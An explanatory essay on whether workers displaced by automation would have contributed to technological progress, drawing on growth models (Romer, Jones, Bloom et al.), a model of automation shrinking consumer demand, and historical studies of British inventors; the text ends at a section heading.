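# Would the people displaced by automation have driven economic progress?

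## The claim and what it assumes

Automation is the use of machines or programs to do work that people did before. Economists have argued for more than two centuries about its effect on jobs and wages, and a related argument concerns its effect on progress. Some writers hold that when automation leaves many people idle (without paid work, by choice or not), society loses the inventions, improvements and new firms those people would have produced. Others reply that new technology has always come from a small group whom automation hardly affects, so idleness among the rest does little to slow progress, whatever harm it does them.

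The claim has a strong form and a weak form, which are easy to confuse. The strong form is that the next advances would have come largely from the people who lose their work. The weak form is that some of those people would have produced advances, and that this is enough to matter. Evidence that most inventors are scientists and engineers with secure posts would refute the strong form but not the weak one, because a small fraction of a very large number can still be a large number. A few examples of laid-off machinists with good patents show that some displaced people would have contributed, but not that their contribution would have been large enough to matter.

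The economist David R. Henderson gave a recent version of the claim in *The Unseen Costs of a Universal Basic Income* (2026), an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Henderson imagines that the US government had introduced one soon after 1900, when about 40 percent of American workers worked on farms. Tractors and fertiliser would still have pushed people off the land, but millions of them would then have stayed out of the factories, and the country would have had fewer cars, trucks and washing machines. This is hard to dispute if people would have stopped working. But the claim about progress is that some new goods would never have been thought of, and a fall in production doesn't establish that. A summary in the Hoover Institution's daily report of 14 May 2026 came closer to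 this claim when it described the loss as "the creative industry of vast numbers of workers". The loss of new ideas needs a separate argument, since a person can work in a washing machine factory for forty years without changing how the machines are made.

Henderson also objects to idleness rather than to automation itself. He expects new jobs to replace the old ones, as they did before, unless a government pays people not to take them. The economist James Steuart made a similar distinction in 1767, when he wrote that he would disapprove of machinery only where it "might force a man to be idle" when he had no other way to earn his bread (cited in Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015, *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*).

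Three views of where progress comes from underlie the dispute. The first, held by the economist Edmund Phelps in *Mass Flourishing and Economic Dynamism* (2024), is that progress needs broad participation. The second is that a small group is enough. The economic historian Joel Mokyr writes in *Bottom-up or top-down?* (2018) that the people who advanced the technological frontier "remained a small minority". The third and newest is that AI will supply the ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models in which this is possible, though in some of them the sectors and tasks that are hardest to improve still hold growth back. Someone who takes this last view can expect mass idleness and rapid progress at the same time. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), describes a scenario by the AI company Anthropic in which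 output grows by 15.4 percent a year while unemployment stands at 12 percent.

### What counts as progress

An invention is a new device, method or idea, whether or not anyone uses it. An innovation is an invention or improvement that someone has used in production or sold. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), the international guide to innovation statistics, requires implementation, so an unused prototype does not count. Diffusion is the spread of an innovation to new users. Under the manual's definition, a firm that adopts a method already common elsewhere has also innovated.

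Invention and wide adoption can be decades apart. The reed-maker John Kay invented the flying shuttle, a device that made handloom weaving faster, in 1733. By Mokyr's account, the British cotton and woollen industries took a few decades to adopt it widely, over loud protests from weavers. Whatever it added to those industries' output came mostly with adoption. A country with an idle workforce might therefore lose few inventions and still progress more slowly, because somebody has to install, adapt and repair what inventors come up with.

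Economists usually measure technological progress by growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that additional labour and capital do not account for. This measure includes gains from both new engines and better-arranged warehouses, as well as errors in measuring output, labour and capital. Phelps reports that cumulative US growth in total factor productivity fell from 0.446 over 1950–70 to 0.243 over 1970–90. These figures show that progress slowed, but they do not show whose contributions were missing.

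### Who counts as displaced

A displaced worker is someone who lost a job, or never got one, because a machine or program does the work. That person may now have another job, be unemployed, or be outside the labour force. Unemployed people have no job and are looking for one. People outside the labour force have no job and are not looking, among them students, carers, the retired and those who have given up.

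The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) counts 3.3 million such workers displaced from January 2023 through December 2025. They were aged 20 and over, had held a job for at least three years, and lost or left it because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. By January 2026, 66.1 percent had work again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were outside the labour force, so about 1.1 million of the 3.3 million displaced workers were idle.

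The bureau's definition of displaced workers doesn't match the one the argument about automation needs. It includes people whose factory moved abroad, but excludes anyone with a shorter tenure and graduates whom no firm hired because a program now does the junior work. A more AI-specific figure comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whose *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) counts announced job cuts by the reason employers give. Employers cited AI for 116,175 announced US cuts from January through August 2026, about 22 percent of the total and more than for any other reason. But the announced cuts may not all happen, and a company may have its own motives for naming AI.

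### Patents and comparisons

Much of the evidence on who invents comes from patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and researchers value the records because each carries a date and the inventors' names. The records cover only the inventions that somebody thought worth filing. Applicants filed a record 3.7 million patents worldwide in 2024, according to the business school IESE's *Many of the patents companies file are useless* (2026). Researchers judge a patent's importance by how many later patents cite it, or by how the owner's share price moves when the patent office grants it, and most patents score poorly on both measures.

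Patents are also a poor measure of innovation. *Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of patents with descriptions of consumer goods and found that more than half of product innovations came from firms that do not patent. An earlier version under the same title (Moreira, Argente and Hanley, 2023) estimated from a model that 62 percent of patents lead to no new product. Some large firms file patents to keep competitors out. A patent count can therefore include filings that nobody intends to use and omit a machine operator who finds a way to halve the scrap. The omission is probably the more serious problem here, because it leaves out the very people whose contributions are in dispute and so biases patent-based evidence towards the view that a small group is enough to drive progress.

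The number of new firms or patents in a town may fall for reasons unrelated to automation, so even a good measure of innovation needs a comparison. Researchers often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a similar unaffected group from the change in the affected group. Suppose, with invented figures, that robots replace a third of the factory workers in one town, and the number of new firms there then falls from 40 a year to 34. In a similar town without robots, it falls from 42 to 40. The estimated effect of the robots is −6 − (−2) = −4, or four fewer new firms a year.

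The estimate is valid only if both towns would have followed the same path without the robots. It is also wrong if some displaced workers move to the second town and start firms there, because each move lowers the first town's figure and raises the second's. And if an entrepreneur elsewhere launches the product that a displaced worker would have launched, the comparison still shows a loss in the first town, although the country has lost nothing.

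### The loss as a formula

The direct loss can be set out as a product of four terms:

L = N × p × v × (1 − r)

N is the number of people displaced, p is the share of them who would have contributed to progress, and v is the average value of a contribution. Replaceability, r, is the extent to which others would have produced the same advance soon afterwards, from 0 (nobody would have) to 1 (somebody always would have). Multiplying p, v and (1 − r) gives the average counterfactual contribution of a displaced person, which is what they would have added that nobody else would have.

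Suppose, using invented numbers, that N is one million, r is 0.5, and v is 1, so that L counts contributions. If p, the share of displaced people who would have contributed, is 1 in 1,000, there are 1,000 would-be contributors, others make up for half of them, and the loss is 500 contributions. If p is 1 in 10,000, the loss is 50. This tenfold gap comes entirely from the assumption about how common contributors are. Replaceability matters as much. With p at 1 in 1,000, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 500 to 100. Replacing the million with the 116,175 announced cuts, and returning r to 0.5, gives about 58 lost contributions at the higher share and about 6 at the lower, though the terms other than N are still invented.

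Each term depends on an assumption about innovation. For N, the assumption is that displacement stops people from contributing to it. That may be false for the two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers who found new jobs, though it may still be true of some of them. A laid-off engineer who now drives a van counts as re-employed but no longer improves machines.

Any value of p assumes something about how widely the ability and the opportunity to contribute are spread, and whether the displaced have their share of both. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reports that the technology workers who lost their jobs in 2025 worked mainly in customer support, operations and middle management. Someone who thinks progress comes from laboratories will put p for such people near zero, while someone who thinks support staff are the first to learn what is wrong with a product will put it much higher.

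The disagreement is partly about what counts as a contribution, and the definition affects both p and v. Mokyr describes the great inventors of the Industrial Revolution as depending on hundreds of lesser-known artisans who refined their designs and thousands of skilled workers who turned blueprints into working machines. Counting all of these people raises p and lowers the average v, so both values must come from the same definition. Suppose (the figures are again hypothetical) that 1 worker in 10 would make an improvement worth $1,000 and 1 in 10,000 an invention worth $10 million. With a million displaced and r at 0.5, the improvements come to $50 million and the inventions to $500 million. Combining the broad definition's p of 1 in 10 with the narrow definition's v of $10 million would wrongly put the loss at $500 billion.

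Using an average for v adds two more assumptions. The first is that the average is informative. If a few contributions account for most of the value, the loss from any particular million people could be close to zero or immense. The second is that contributions simply add up. Mokyr finds a "deep complementarity" between inventors and the skilled workmen who built their designs. Where that holds, losing the workmen also makes the remaining inventors' work less valuable.

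The value of r is high if advances arrive when the time is ripe, whoever makes them, and low if they depend on particular people. The view that AI will supply the ideas amounts to setting r close to 1, with machines as the replacements, which makes L close to zero however large the other terms are. But r probably falls as N grows. Other toolmakers can have the idea that a displaced toolmaker would have had, but not if automation has displaced them too. A value of r estimated from the loss of individuals would therefore be too high for mass displacement.

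In these terms, the weak claim requires only that the whole product be large enough to notice. The strong claim requires L to be a large part of all the progress that would otherwise have occurred. If an economy produced 100,000 contributions of equal value over the same period, a loss of 500 would be 0.5% of them, which might support the weak claim but would refute the strong one.

The formula leaves out some effects, including lost training and lost customers. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) warns that automating the tasks around innovation can erode the human capabilities on which innovation relies. This can happen to people who keep their jobs and so are never counted in N. *The AI Layoff Trap* points out that displaced workers are also consumers, so when nothing replaces their income, every firm's revenue falls. If a smaller market gives firms less reason to develop new products,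 this also harms inventors who were never at risk of displacement.

Freed time works in the opposite direction, because some of the displaced may produce things that a job would have left them no time for. Sam Altman's remark that a basic income would pay off even if only 10 percent of people created something new with it, quoted in Slashdot's *VC, Entrepreneur Says Basic Income Would Work*, reflects this hope. Gains may also come in the next generation. Mokyr and colleagues note that the children of displaced handloom weavers could become trained engineers and telegraph operators. If such gains were large enough, displacement would add to progress on balance, even with a positive L.

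## How growth depends on the number of people who invent and the number who buy

Growth theory addresses what each lost contribution would have been worth to everyone else, which a count of contributions does not show. In its standard models, a country's income depends on how many people look for new ideas. Displacement can also do harm in these models by reducing the number of buyers, because inventors need enough sales to recover the cost of an invention.

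### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Most goods are rival, which means that one person's use limits another's. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use the same one at once. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) builds a theory of growth on this difference. In one of its examples, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a computer disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To make 200,000 drives a year, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design.

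*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), by the economist Charles Jones, explains how incomes depend on the number of people looking for new ideas. Equipping a million workers with computers takes a million computers, so income depends on the number of computers per worker. But a million workers can share a spreadsheet program that was written once, so for programs, income depends on the total stock rather than the number per worker. If people produce ideas, and more people looking for ideas find more of them, then everyone's income depends on how many people are looking.

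Michael Kremer tested this reasoning on the period from one million BC to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He added Malthus's assumption that technology limits how many people the land can support. More people then find more ideas, which allow still more people to live, so population should grow faster the larger it already is. Kremer found that it did for most of history. Among societies with no technological contact, those that started with more people also had faster technological change. Athenarium's online essay *The population-technology dynamic* quotes the ranking, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia, and finally Tasmania, where people lacked even boomerangs and bone needles.

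A comparison of four regions cannot separate the effect of population from the effects of other differences, such as crops, animals and trade. A large population also has more customers, not only more potential inventors. Kremer's evidence concerns how many people exist, whereas automation changes how they spend their time, so the evidence supports the claim about displaced workers only if people need jobs to have ideas.

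### The idea production function

The idea production function relates the rate of new ideas to the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas:

dA/dt = δ S^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which also represents the level of productivity here, and dA/dt is how much researchers add to it per year. S is the number of researchers, and the constant δ (delta) sets how productive they are overall. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's discoveries. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. If it is below 1, duplication makes the increase smaller. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above 0, old ideas help researchers find new ones, as calculus helps an engineer. If it is below 0, earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas, so each new one takes more work.

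Romer set both exponents to 1. Romer's S measures education and training rather than the number of people. Dividing both sides by A then gives a growth rate of δS, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth in the model was "more like an assumption than a result".

Jones (1995) objected that this prediction did not fit the record of the industrial economies, where research had expanded greatly and growth had not sped up. The remedy was to let φ be less than 1. Dividing by A now gives a growth rate of δS^λ / A^(1−φ). This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, the top grows at λn. If ideas grow at the rate g, the bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate:

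g = λn / (1 − φ)

Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. Their number still affects the level of productivity, which in the long run is proportional to S^(λ/(1−φ)). Jones estimates from US data that 1 − φ is about 3 if λ is 1, which makes φ about −2.

Suppose that (1 − φ)/λ is 3 and that an economy permanently loses 10 percent of its researchers. In the long run, productivity will be about 3.5 percent lower than it would have been, since 0.9^(1/3) is about 0.965. The table shows how this loss grows over time and compares it with the loss in Romer's version. It assumes that λ is 1 and that productivity was growing by 1 percent a year before the cut.

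| Years after the cut | Productivity loss if φ = −2 | Productivity loss if φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 25 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Long run | 3.5% | no limit |

The two versions are hard to tell apart for the first decade or so. They diverge later because, with φ at −2, the ideas the missing researchers would have found are still available, which makes discovery easier for the remaining researchers than it would have been. In this sense the missing researchers are replaceable, although others may find their ideas decades later than they would have.

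The loss can also be expressed as a delay. With φ at −2, growth of 1 percent a year requires the number of researchers to grow by 3 percent a year. At that rate, the number recovers from a 10 percent cut in about three and a half years. The economy eventually reaches every level of productivity it would have reached without the cut, but about three and a half years later.

These figures vary widely between technologies. Jones puts 1 − φ at about 0.2 for computer chips and at 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. At 0.2, a 10 percent cut in chip researchers would eventually leave the number of transistors on a chip 41 percent below its old path. But that number was growing by about 35 percent a year, so the delay would be only a year and a half.

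If the number of researchers in the 1 percent economy permanently stopped growing, the growth rate would halve in about 33 years, and after 50 years productivity would be 18 percent lower than otherwise. On these assumptions, automation that closed off the usual way into research would do far more damage than automation that caused a one-time loss of a tenth of today's researchers.

### Who counts as a researcher

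In this equation, displacing people who do no research leaves S unchanged, so the stock of ideas would grow at the same rate even if a million cashiers lost their jobs.

Losing workers could reduce output even if it didn't reduce the number of ideas. Jones notes that the share of Americans in work rose from about 55 percent in 1950 to about 62 percent, which added roughly 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in income per person. If automation pushed the share back to 55 percent and the machines produced nothing in place of the lost workers, income per person would fall by about 11 percent. Henderson's missing washing machines are an example of this kind of loss. In practice the fall would be smaller, because firms buy machines that produce something.

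The result about cashiers follows from how economists chose to define S rather than from data. Romer left ordinary labour out of the research equation largely for convenience. This takes to an extreme the plausible view that research relies mostly on trained people and existing knowledge. Jones suspects that official figures undercount research, and suggests that it should arguably include the effort of starting a firm. Models of learning by doing, in which knowledge grows as a by-product of production, have no separate group of researchers to protect.

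In a hypothetical economy of 100 million workers, 1 million are researchers, and automation displaces 10 million of the others. If only researchers find ideas, no research effort is lost. If each ordinary worker contributes a thousandth as much as a researcher, the displacement removes 0.9 percent of total research effort and lowers long-run productivity by 0.3 percent. If each contributes a hundredth as much, the losses are 5 percent and 1.7 percent. That 1.7 percent fall in productivity would be enough for the weak claim. The strong claim requires ordinary workers to do most of the inventing, so each would have to contribute much more.

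Displaced workers could also add to S by moving into research. In the same example, if 1 in 100 of the 10 million became a researcher as good as the existing ones, S would rise by 10 percent and long-run productivity by about 3.2 percent. The share of people in research has risen before, though not through displaced workers moving into it. In Jones's rough account of US growth since the 1950s, income per person grew by about 2 percent a year, of which this rising share contributed 0.7 percentage points and population growth only 0.3. Much of the shift into research happened through schools and universities, and it took decades.

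### More inventors and slower growth

More researchers have not brought faster growth, because each one achieves less and less. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found this decline in several industries. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In an earlier version under the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) made the comparison for the whole US economy. They measured the output of ideas by growth in total factor productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the pay of college-educated men. By this measure, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by a little under half. Research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher,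 had fallen 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate it halves about every 13 years, so a country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

Displacing 10,000 researchers would do less harm now than in the 1930s, because they would be a much smaller share of the research workforce. But an economy that needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate will probably grow more slowly if their number shrinks.

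The same figures can also be read as favouring broad participation. Bloom and colleagues measure research by what organisations spend on it. If a large part of progress in the 1930s came from mechanics, farmers and small firms with no research budget, then spending greatly understates the research effort at the start. In that case, effort has risen less than 23-fold, and research productivity has fallen less than estimated. The figures can't settle who counts as S, because they depend on who is counted.

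Counts of inventors show the same puzzle over a shorter period. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) links patents to US employment records for more than 760,000 inventors. After 2005, inventors' share of the workforce rose by over 70 percent, while productivity growth slowed markedly. With the exponents used above, a 70 percent rise in researchers should eventually raise productivity by 19 percent.

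Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag think that part of the slowdown comes from where inventors work. The share employed by large, old firms rose from 48 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in 2016. Inventors hired by these firms earn 12.6 percent more than those who join young firms, and produce 6 to 11 percent less. In their model, an established firm may hire an inventor to stop a rival from using an idea, and then leave the idea unused. But lower output per inventor can't explain much of the slowdown. Even if all nine percentage points had come from young firms, total inventive output would have fallen by less than 1 percent. The damage could be larger if the unused ideas would have replaced whole products, which a count of patents would not show.

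On this evidence, adding inventors does little if they join firms that have a reason not to use their ideas, and losing some of those inventors does little harm. An inventor who leaves a large firm for a small one might even produce more, which helps laid-off engineers but not cashiers.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that research has become less productive. They followed the patenting of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose. Firms that increased their patenting also became more productive, and this link stayed fairly steady. But the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell.

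EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from a Washington research group, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding more and better researchers is enough to speed up growth. If Fort and colleagues are right, more researchers will still produce more ideas, but something else is holding growth back. That could include a shortage of people who install and adapt new technology, or of customers who pay for it, in which case displacement could slow progress even if no inventors were displaced. The cause could also be unrelated to displacement. Fort and colleagues also treat patents as ideas, so patents filed only to keep competitors out would inflate their finding.

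### Why inventors need customers

A design costs the same whether a firm sells one copy or a million, so the firm's profit depends on the size of the market. In an example with invented prices, the 10,000 hours spent designing Romer's disk drive cost $1 million, and each drive sells for $15 more than it costs to make. With 100,000 buyers, the firm earns $1.5 million and recovers the cost of the design. If displacement left only 60,000 people able to afford the drive, the firm would earn $900,000, less than the design cost. It would not design the drive, and even those 60,000 people would go without it.

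Evidence that invention follows the market goes back to the economist Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). Schmookler found that patents on railway equipment rose and fell with investment in railways, and that investment tended to change direction before patents did. This suggests that demand led to inventions, although a railway boom also lets more engineers notice what needs improving.

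Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn dealt with that problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by using changes in the age of the US population, which the drug industry could not have caused. As the baby boomers aged, the market for some kinds of drug grew and the market for others shrank. Companies brought out many more new drugs where the market had grown. This is strong evidence that market size affects which drugs companies invent. It is weaker evidence that a poorer population would get fewer new drugs overall, because a company can respond to a growing market by moving its chemists from one disease to another.

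Theories differ on whether total market size affects growth. In Romer's model, larger markets bring more research and faster growth only if they contain more education and training in total; the number of ordinary workers has no effect. With fewer workers to operate new machines, each design earns less, but the value of skilled people's work in factories falls by the same proportion. Skilled people have no reason to leave research for production, so research continues at the same pace.

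Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* starts from the observation that a larger economy offers inventors larger rewards, yet economies have grown much larger without growing faster. One explanation in this line of work is that a bigger market supports more kinds of product, and the extra researchers spread across them. If so, a smaller market would offer fewer kinds of product, but each would improve as quickly as before. Jones doubts this explanation because research productivity has also been falling within individual products such as chips and seeds.

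### When displaced workers stop buying

*The AI Layoff Trap* models how far layoffs can shrink a market. Identical firms sell in one sector, and each decides what share of its jobs to give to AI. An automated job produces as much as before at lower cost, but each further job is harder to automate than the last. Workers spend part of their pay on the sector's goods. Those who lose their jobs recover some of their income through new work or public support, and cut their spending in proportion to the income they don't recover. In the basic version, owners spend nothing in the sector.

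With the paper's illustrative values, a job pays 100 and costs 30 to do with AI. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay. Automating the job saves the firm 70. The displaced worker loses 70 in income and so spends 35 less on the sector's goods. If seven firms share that loss equally, each loses 5. The firm that automated still gains 65, while its six rivals lose 30 between them.

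Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group. The group would do best if each firm weighed the saving of 70 against the full loss of 35, but each weighs it only against its own share of that loss, 5. As the number of firms grows, the amount of automation approaches twice what they would choose together. Foreseeing this does not help a firm, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales whatever it does. If the lost spending is greater than the saving and there are no technical obstacles to automation, all the firms automate everything and end up with lower profits.

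The model does not include invention. It takes AI as given, and firms choose only how much of it to use. To draw a conclusion about progress, we have to assume that firms do less research when their sales fall. Suppose that the sector automates a fifth of its jobs and that its own workers are its only customers. For every 100 jobs, sales fall from 5,000 to 4,300, or by 14 percent. If firms everywhere cut research by the same 14 percent, S falls by 14 percent and long-run productivity by about 5 percent. Cashiers who invented nothing would then have contributed to progress by buying what the firms sold.

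That is close to the worst case, because real firms have other customers and much research does not depend on sales. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, who built the model, say the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough. They also consider the case where displaced workers move into better-paid work, in which automation increases spending and firms automate too little. In the past, though, displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

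### Who else could do the buying

The money a firm saves by automating probably goes to its owners. In the model, sales fall by less if owners spend part of their profits in the sector. With the values above, the loss disappears once owners spend half of the saving there, the same share that workers spend of their pay. According to the paper, owners are likely to spend a smaller share than workers do. Demand is most at risk when machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, because the saving is then small. If AI cost 70 instead of 30, the saving would be only 30 against lost sales of 35, and owners could not make up the loss even by spending all of it.

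Owners may spend or invest elsewhere the money they do not spend in this sector, which a one-sector model does not include. The buyers can also be companies, as they were for railway equipment in Schmookler's example. If profits go into machinery and power stations, inventors would have plenty of reason to improve them, but less incentive to invent things for ordinary households.

Rich buyers can even be better for inventors than ordinary ones. In *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations* (2006), Reto Foellmi and Josef Zweimüller modelled an economy in which people buy necessities first and new goods only when they can afford them. Greater inequality lets an inventor charge the rich more, but it also shrinks the market and makes the poor wait longer for new goods. In their model the higher price matters more, so inequality raises the reward for inventing. This goes against the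 fear that mass displacement must leave inventors with too few customers, though the result is theoretical.

Public transfers would replace displaced workers' lost income more directly. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that a universal basic income would not reduce automation, because a firm gains just as much from replacing a worker when everyone receives a cheque. But the payment would still encourage invention by raising spending, because a firm's incentive to design a new product depends on how much people can spend, whatever the source of the money. However, restoring displaced workers' income in full could take the entire gain from automating. In the example, each displaced worker's income falls by 70, which is also the amount the employer saves. If AI cost 10 instead of 30, the employer would save 90, leaving 20 after the worker's income was restored.

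A government can also pay for research directly. Romer observes that our understanding of electromagnetism came from universities, while magnetic tape and the home video recorder came from private firms trying to make a profit. Public money could keep university research going through a collapse in consumer spending, but private firms would still need people to buy the products they develop.

A country that automated quickly could export to replace the customers it lost at home, and so keep inventing even with much of its own population out of work. Jones remarks that nobody expects Luxembourg or Singapore to grow only through the ideas of its own researchers, and their firms need not depend on local buyers either. But exports could not replace lost customers for all countries at once. If displacement cut wages everywhere, workers abroad would also have less to spend, and only owners and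 governments could replace the missing demand.

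## Who made the inventions of the last 250 years, and who was displaced by them

Growth models include S, the number of people looking for new ideas, but don't specify who those people are. Economic historians can partly answer this for the past by matching the names of inventors to biographies, patents and census returns. They have found that very few people ever invented anything, but that for much of the last 250 years, many of those few came from a large class of skilled workers. If inventors came only from a closed elite, displacing everyone else would prevent almost no inventions. But if one mechanic in a hundred becomes an inventor, and nobody can tell beforehand which one, a country that loses its mechanics also loses those inventors.

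### Britain's mechanics and engineers

The famous inventors of the British Industrial Revolution, such as the steam engine builder James Watt, number a few dozen. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012) studied 759 people just below them, including engineers, clockmakers, chemists and mechanics, all born between 1660 and 1830. Each had improved some technique, however slightly, but worked mainly at putting techniques to use. Meisenzahl and Mokyr took the names from a biographical dictionary of engineers, Victorian biographies of engineers, other reference works, and histories of single industries such as wool and glass, then checked them against the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* and an index of British patents. Only one of the 759 was a woman, Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone.

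Meisenzahl and Mokyr could trace the education of about 450 of these people. Two-thirds had served an apprenticeship, and a quarter had attended university, though English universities probably taught them little that helped in a workshop. But four in five of the textile improvers have no known training of any kind. Richard Arkwright, who made his fortune from water-powered spinning, had trained as a wigmaker, and Edmund Cartwright, who invented the power loom, was a clergyman.

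Just over 40 percent of the sample, 304 people, never took out a patent. The share was 19 percent in textiles, where rivals could easily copy a machine by looking at it, and 65 percent among instrument makers, whose business depended on their reputation. Some inventors relied on secrecy, including Titus Salt, who became the richest man in Bradford by keeping his method of working alpaca wool secret. Samuel Crompton took out no patent on the mule, perhaps the most productive spinning machine of the age, and eventually had to ask Parliament for a reward.

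Meisenzahl and Mokyr place people of this kind in the most skilled 3 to 5 percent of the labour force, and doubt that the schooling of the poorer two-thirds of the population made much difference. This favours the view that a small group is enough, but the group is much larger than a list of great inventors. Watt complained in 1765 that his chief difficulty in building engines was the smiths' work, and his success depended on John Wilkinson's ability to bore accurate cylinders. Meisenzahl and Mokyr also do not think the craftsmen could have managed alone. Europe had had excellent craftsmen since the late Middle Ages without an industrial revolution.

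Patents give a fuller count of inventors, but less detail about each one. Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, sorted British patents from 1700 to 1849 by the occupation each patentee gave, and worked out which patents belonged to the same person. The data cover 11,243 patents and 8,328 inventors. The table combines Hanlon's occupations into broader groups, and counts a patent once for each of its inventors.

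| Patentee's occupation, 1700–1849 | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, including metals, mining and machine making | 4,820 | 38% |
| Gentlemen and esquires | 2,499 | 20% |
| Engineers | 1,726 | 14% |
| Merchants | 635 | 5% |
| Professional services | 635 | 5% |
| Construction | 410 | 3% |
| Farming, food and drink | 269 | 2% |
| Other or unknown | 1,628 | 13% |

Engineers hardly appear in patent records before 1760, but they had a part in about 10 percent of patents in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 percent in the 1840s and 29 percent in the 1860s. In a summary for the Hoover Institution, Hanlon explains that a typical mid-eighteenth-century inventor was a manufacturer who improved the machines of his own business, while an engineer made a living from invention and design, and sold or licensed the results to others. Engineers averaged 2.07 patents each, against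 1.52 for all inventors, and spread them over more kinds of technology. Owners were also more likely to pay the fees that kept engineers' patents in force.

But engineers came from the trades, and many of them were inventors before they were engineers. Joseph Bramah trained as a carpenter and installed water closets. His patents list him as a cabinet maker in 1778, an engine maker in 1785 and an engineer only from 1795, the year of his hydraulic press. Hanlon compared the output of people like Bramah before and after they began to call themselves engineers, and found that they produced between 0.07 and 0.27 more patents a year afterwards, where the average was 0.32. People may have adopted the title because their inventing was already going well, so the change of occupation may not have caused the whole gain. But the result suggests that a cabinet maker with more time and reason to invent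 could invent more, and that the number of inventions did not depend on talent alone.

Hanlon builds this idea into a growth model based on Romer's. In his model, specialists find more ideas than part-timers, so an economy can grow faster by organising invention better, even if no more people take part. In the idea production function, δ rises even if S does not.

*Knowledge, Human Capital and Economic Development* (Khan, 2015) gives specialists a smaller role. It found that scientists and engineers were poorly represented among Britain's major inventors until late in the nineteenth century. Part of the disagreement may be over who counts as an engineer. Hanlon counts anyone who used the title, whatever his education, so Bramah, who trained as a carpenter, is an engineer in the patent data. On either account, inventors commonly started out in a trade.

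### Whom the records leave out

All these figures describe people who appear in surviving records. The economist David Mowery objects in *Comment on "The Rate and Direction of Invention"* (2012) that the 759 are only the successful improvers, and perhaps only the most successful. Nobody knows how many others tried. Because the sample contains no apprentices who improved nothing, it can't show that apprenticeship made a person more likely to improve a machine. Mowery also finds the line between inventors and improvers unclear, because Meisenzahl and Mokyr draw their inventive "stars" from the same 759 people.

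The sources are also biased. One of the biographical dictionaries that Meisenzahl and Mokyr used gives the bridge builder John Rennie over fourteen pages and the toolmaker Henry Maudslay a page and a half, and it largely omits chemicals, paper, glass and food. Christine MacLeod and Alessandro Nuvolari, in *The Pitfalls of Prosopography* (2006), showed that the *Dictionary of National Biography*'s selection of inventors was skewed too. Victorian editors chose the entries for its first edition, published between 1885 and 1900, and a man who had made one good change to a soap boiler in 1790 had little chance of being included.

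Patents exclude people who cannot afford them. *Institutions and Technological Innovation During Early Economic Growth* (Khan and Sokoloff, 2004) reports that a British patent cost five to ten times the average annual income per person well into the nineteenth century. This probably helps explain why gentlemen account for a fifth of the entries in Hanlon's data. Parliament cut the initial fee in 1852, and filings rose from several hundred a year to several thousand. Some of the extra patents must have come from people who could not have paid before, though a lower price also attracts weaker ideas.

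The engineers' share rose after the 1852 reform, when it should have fallen if high fees had kept many working-class inventors from patenting. This is weak evidence, because about a fifth of patent entries after the reform list no occupation, and the new fee of £25 was still about nine months' pay for a full-time worker. British records therefore understate ordinary workers' contribution by an amount that nobody has been able to measure. The missing improvements were probably smaller on average than the recorded ones, so including them would raise p, the share of people who contribute, more than it would raise the total value of contributions.

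### Educated elites in France and Sweden

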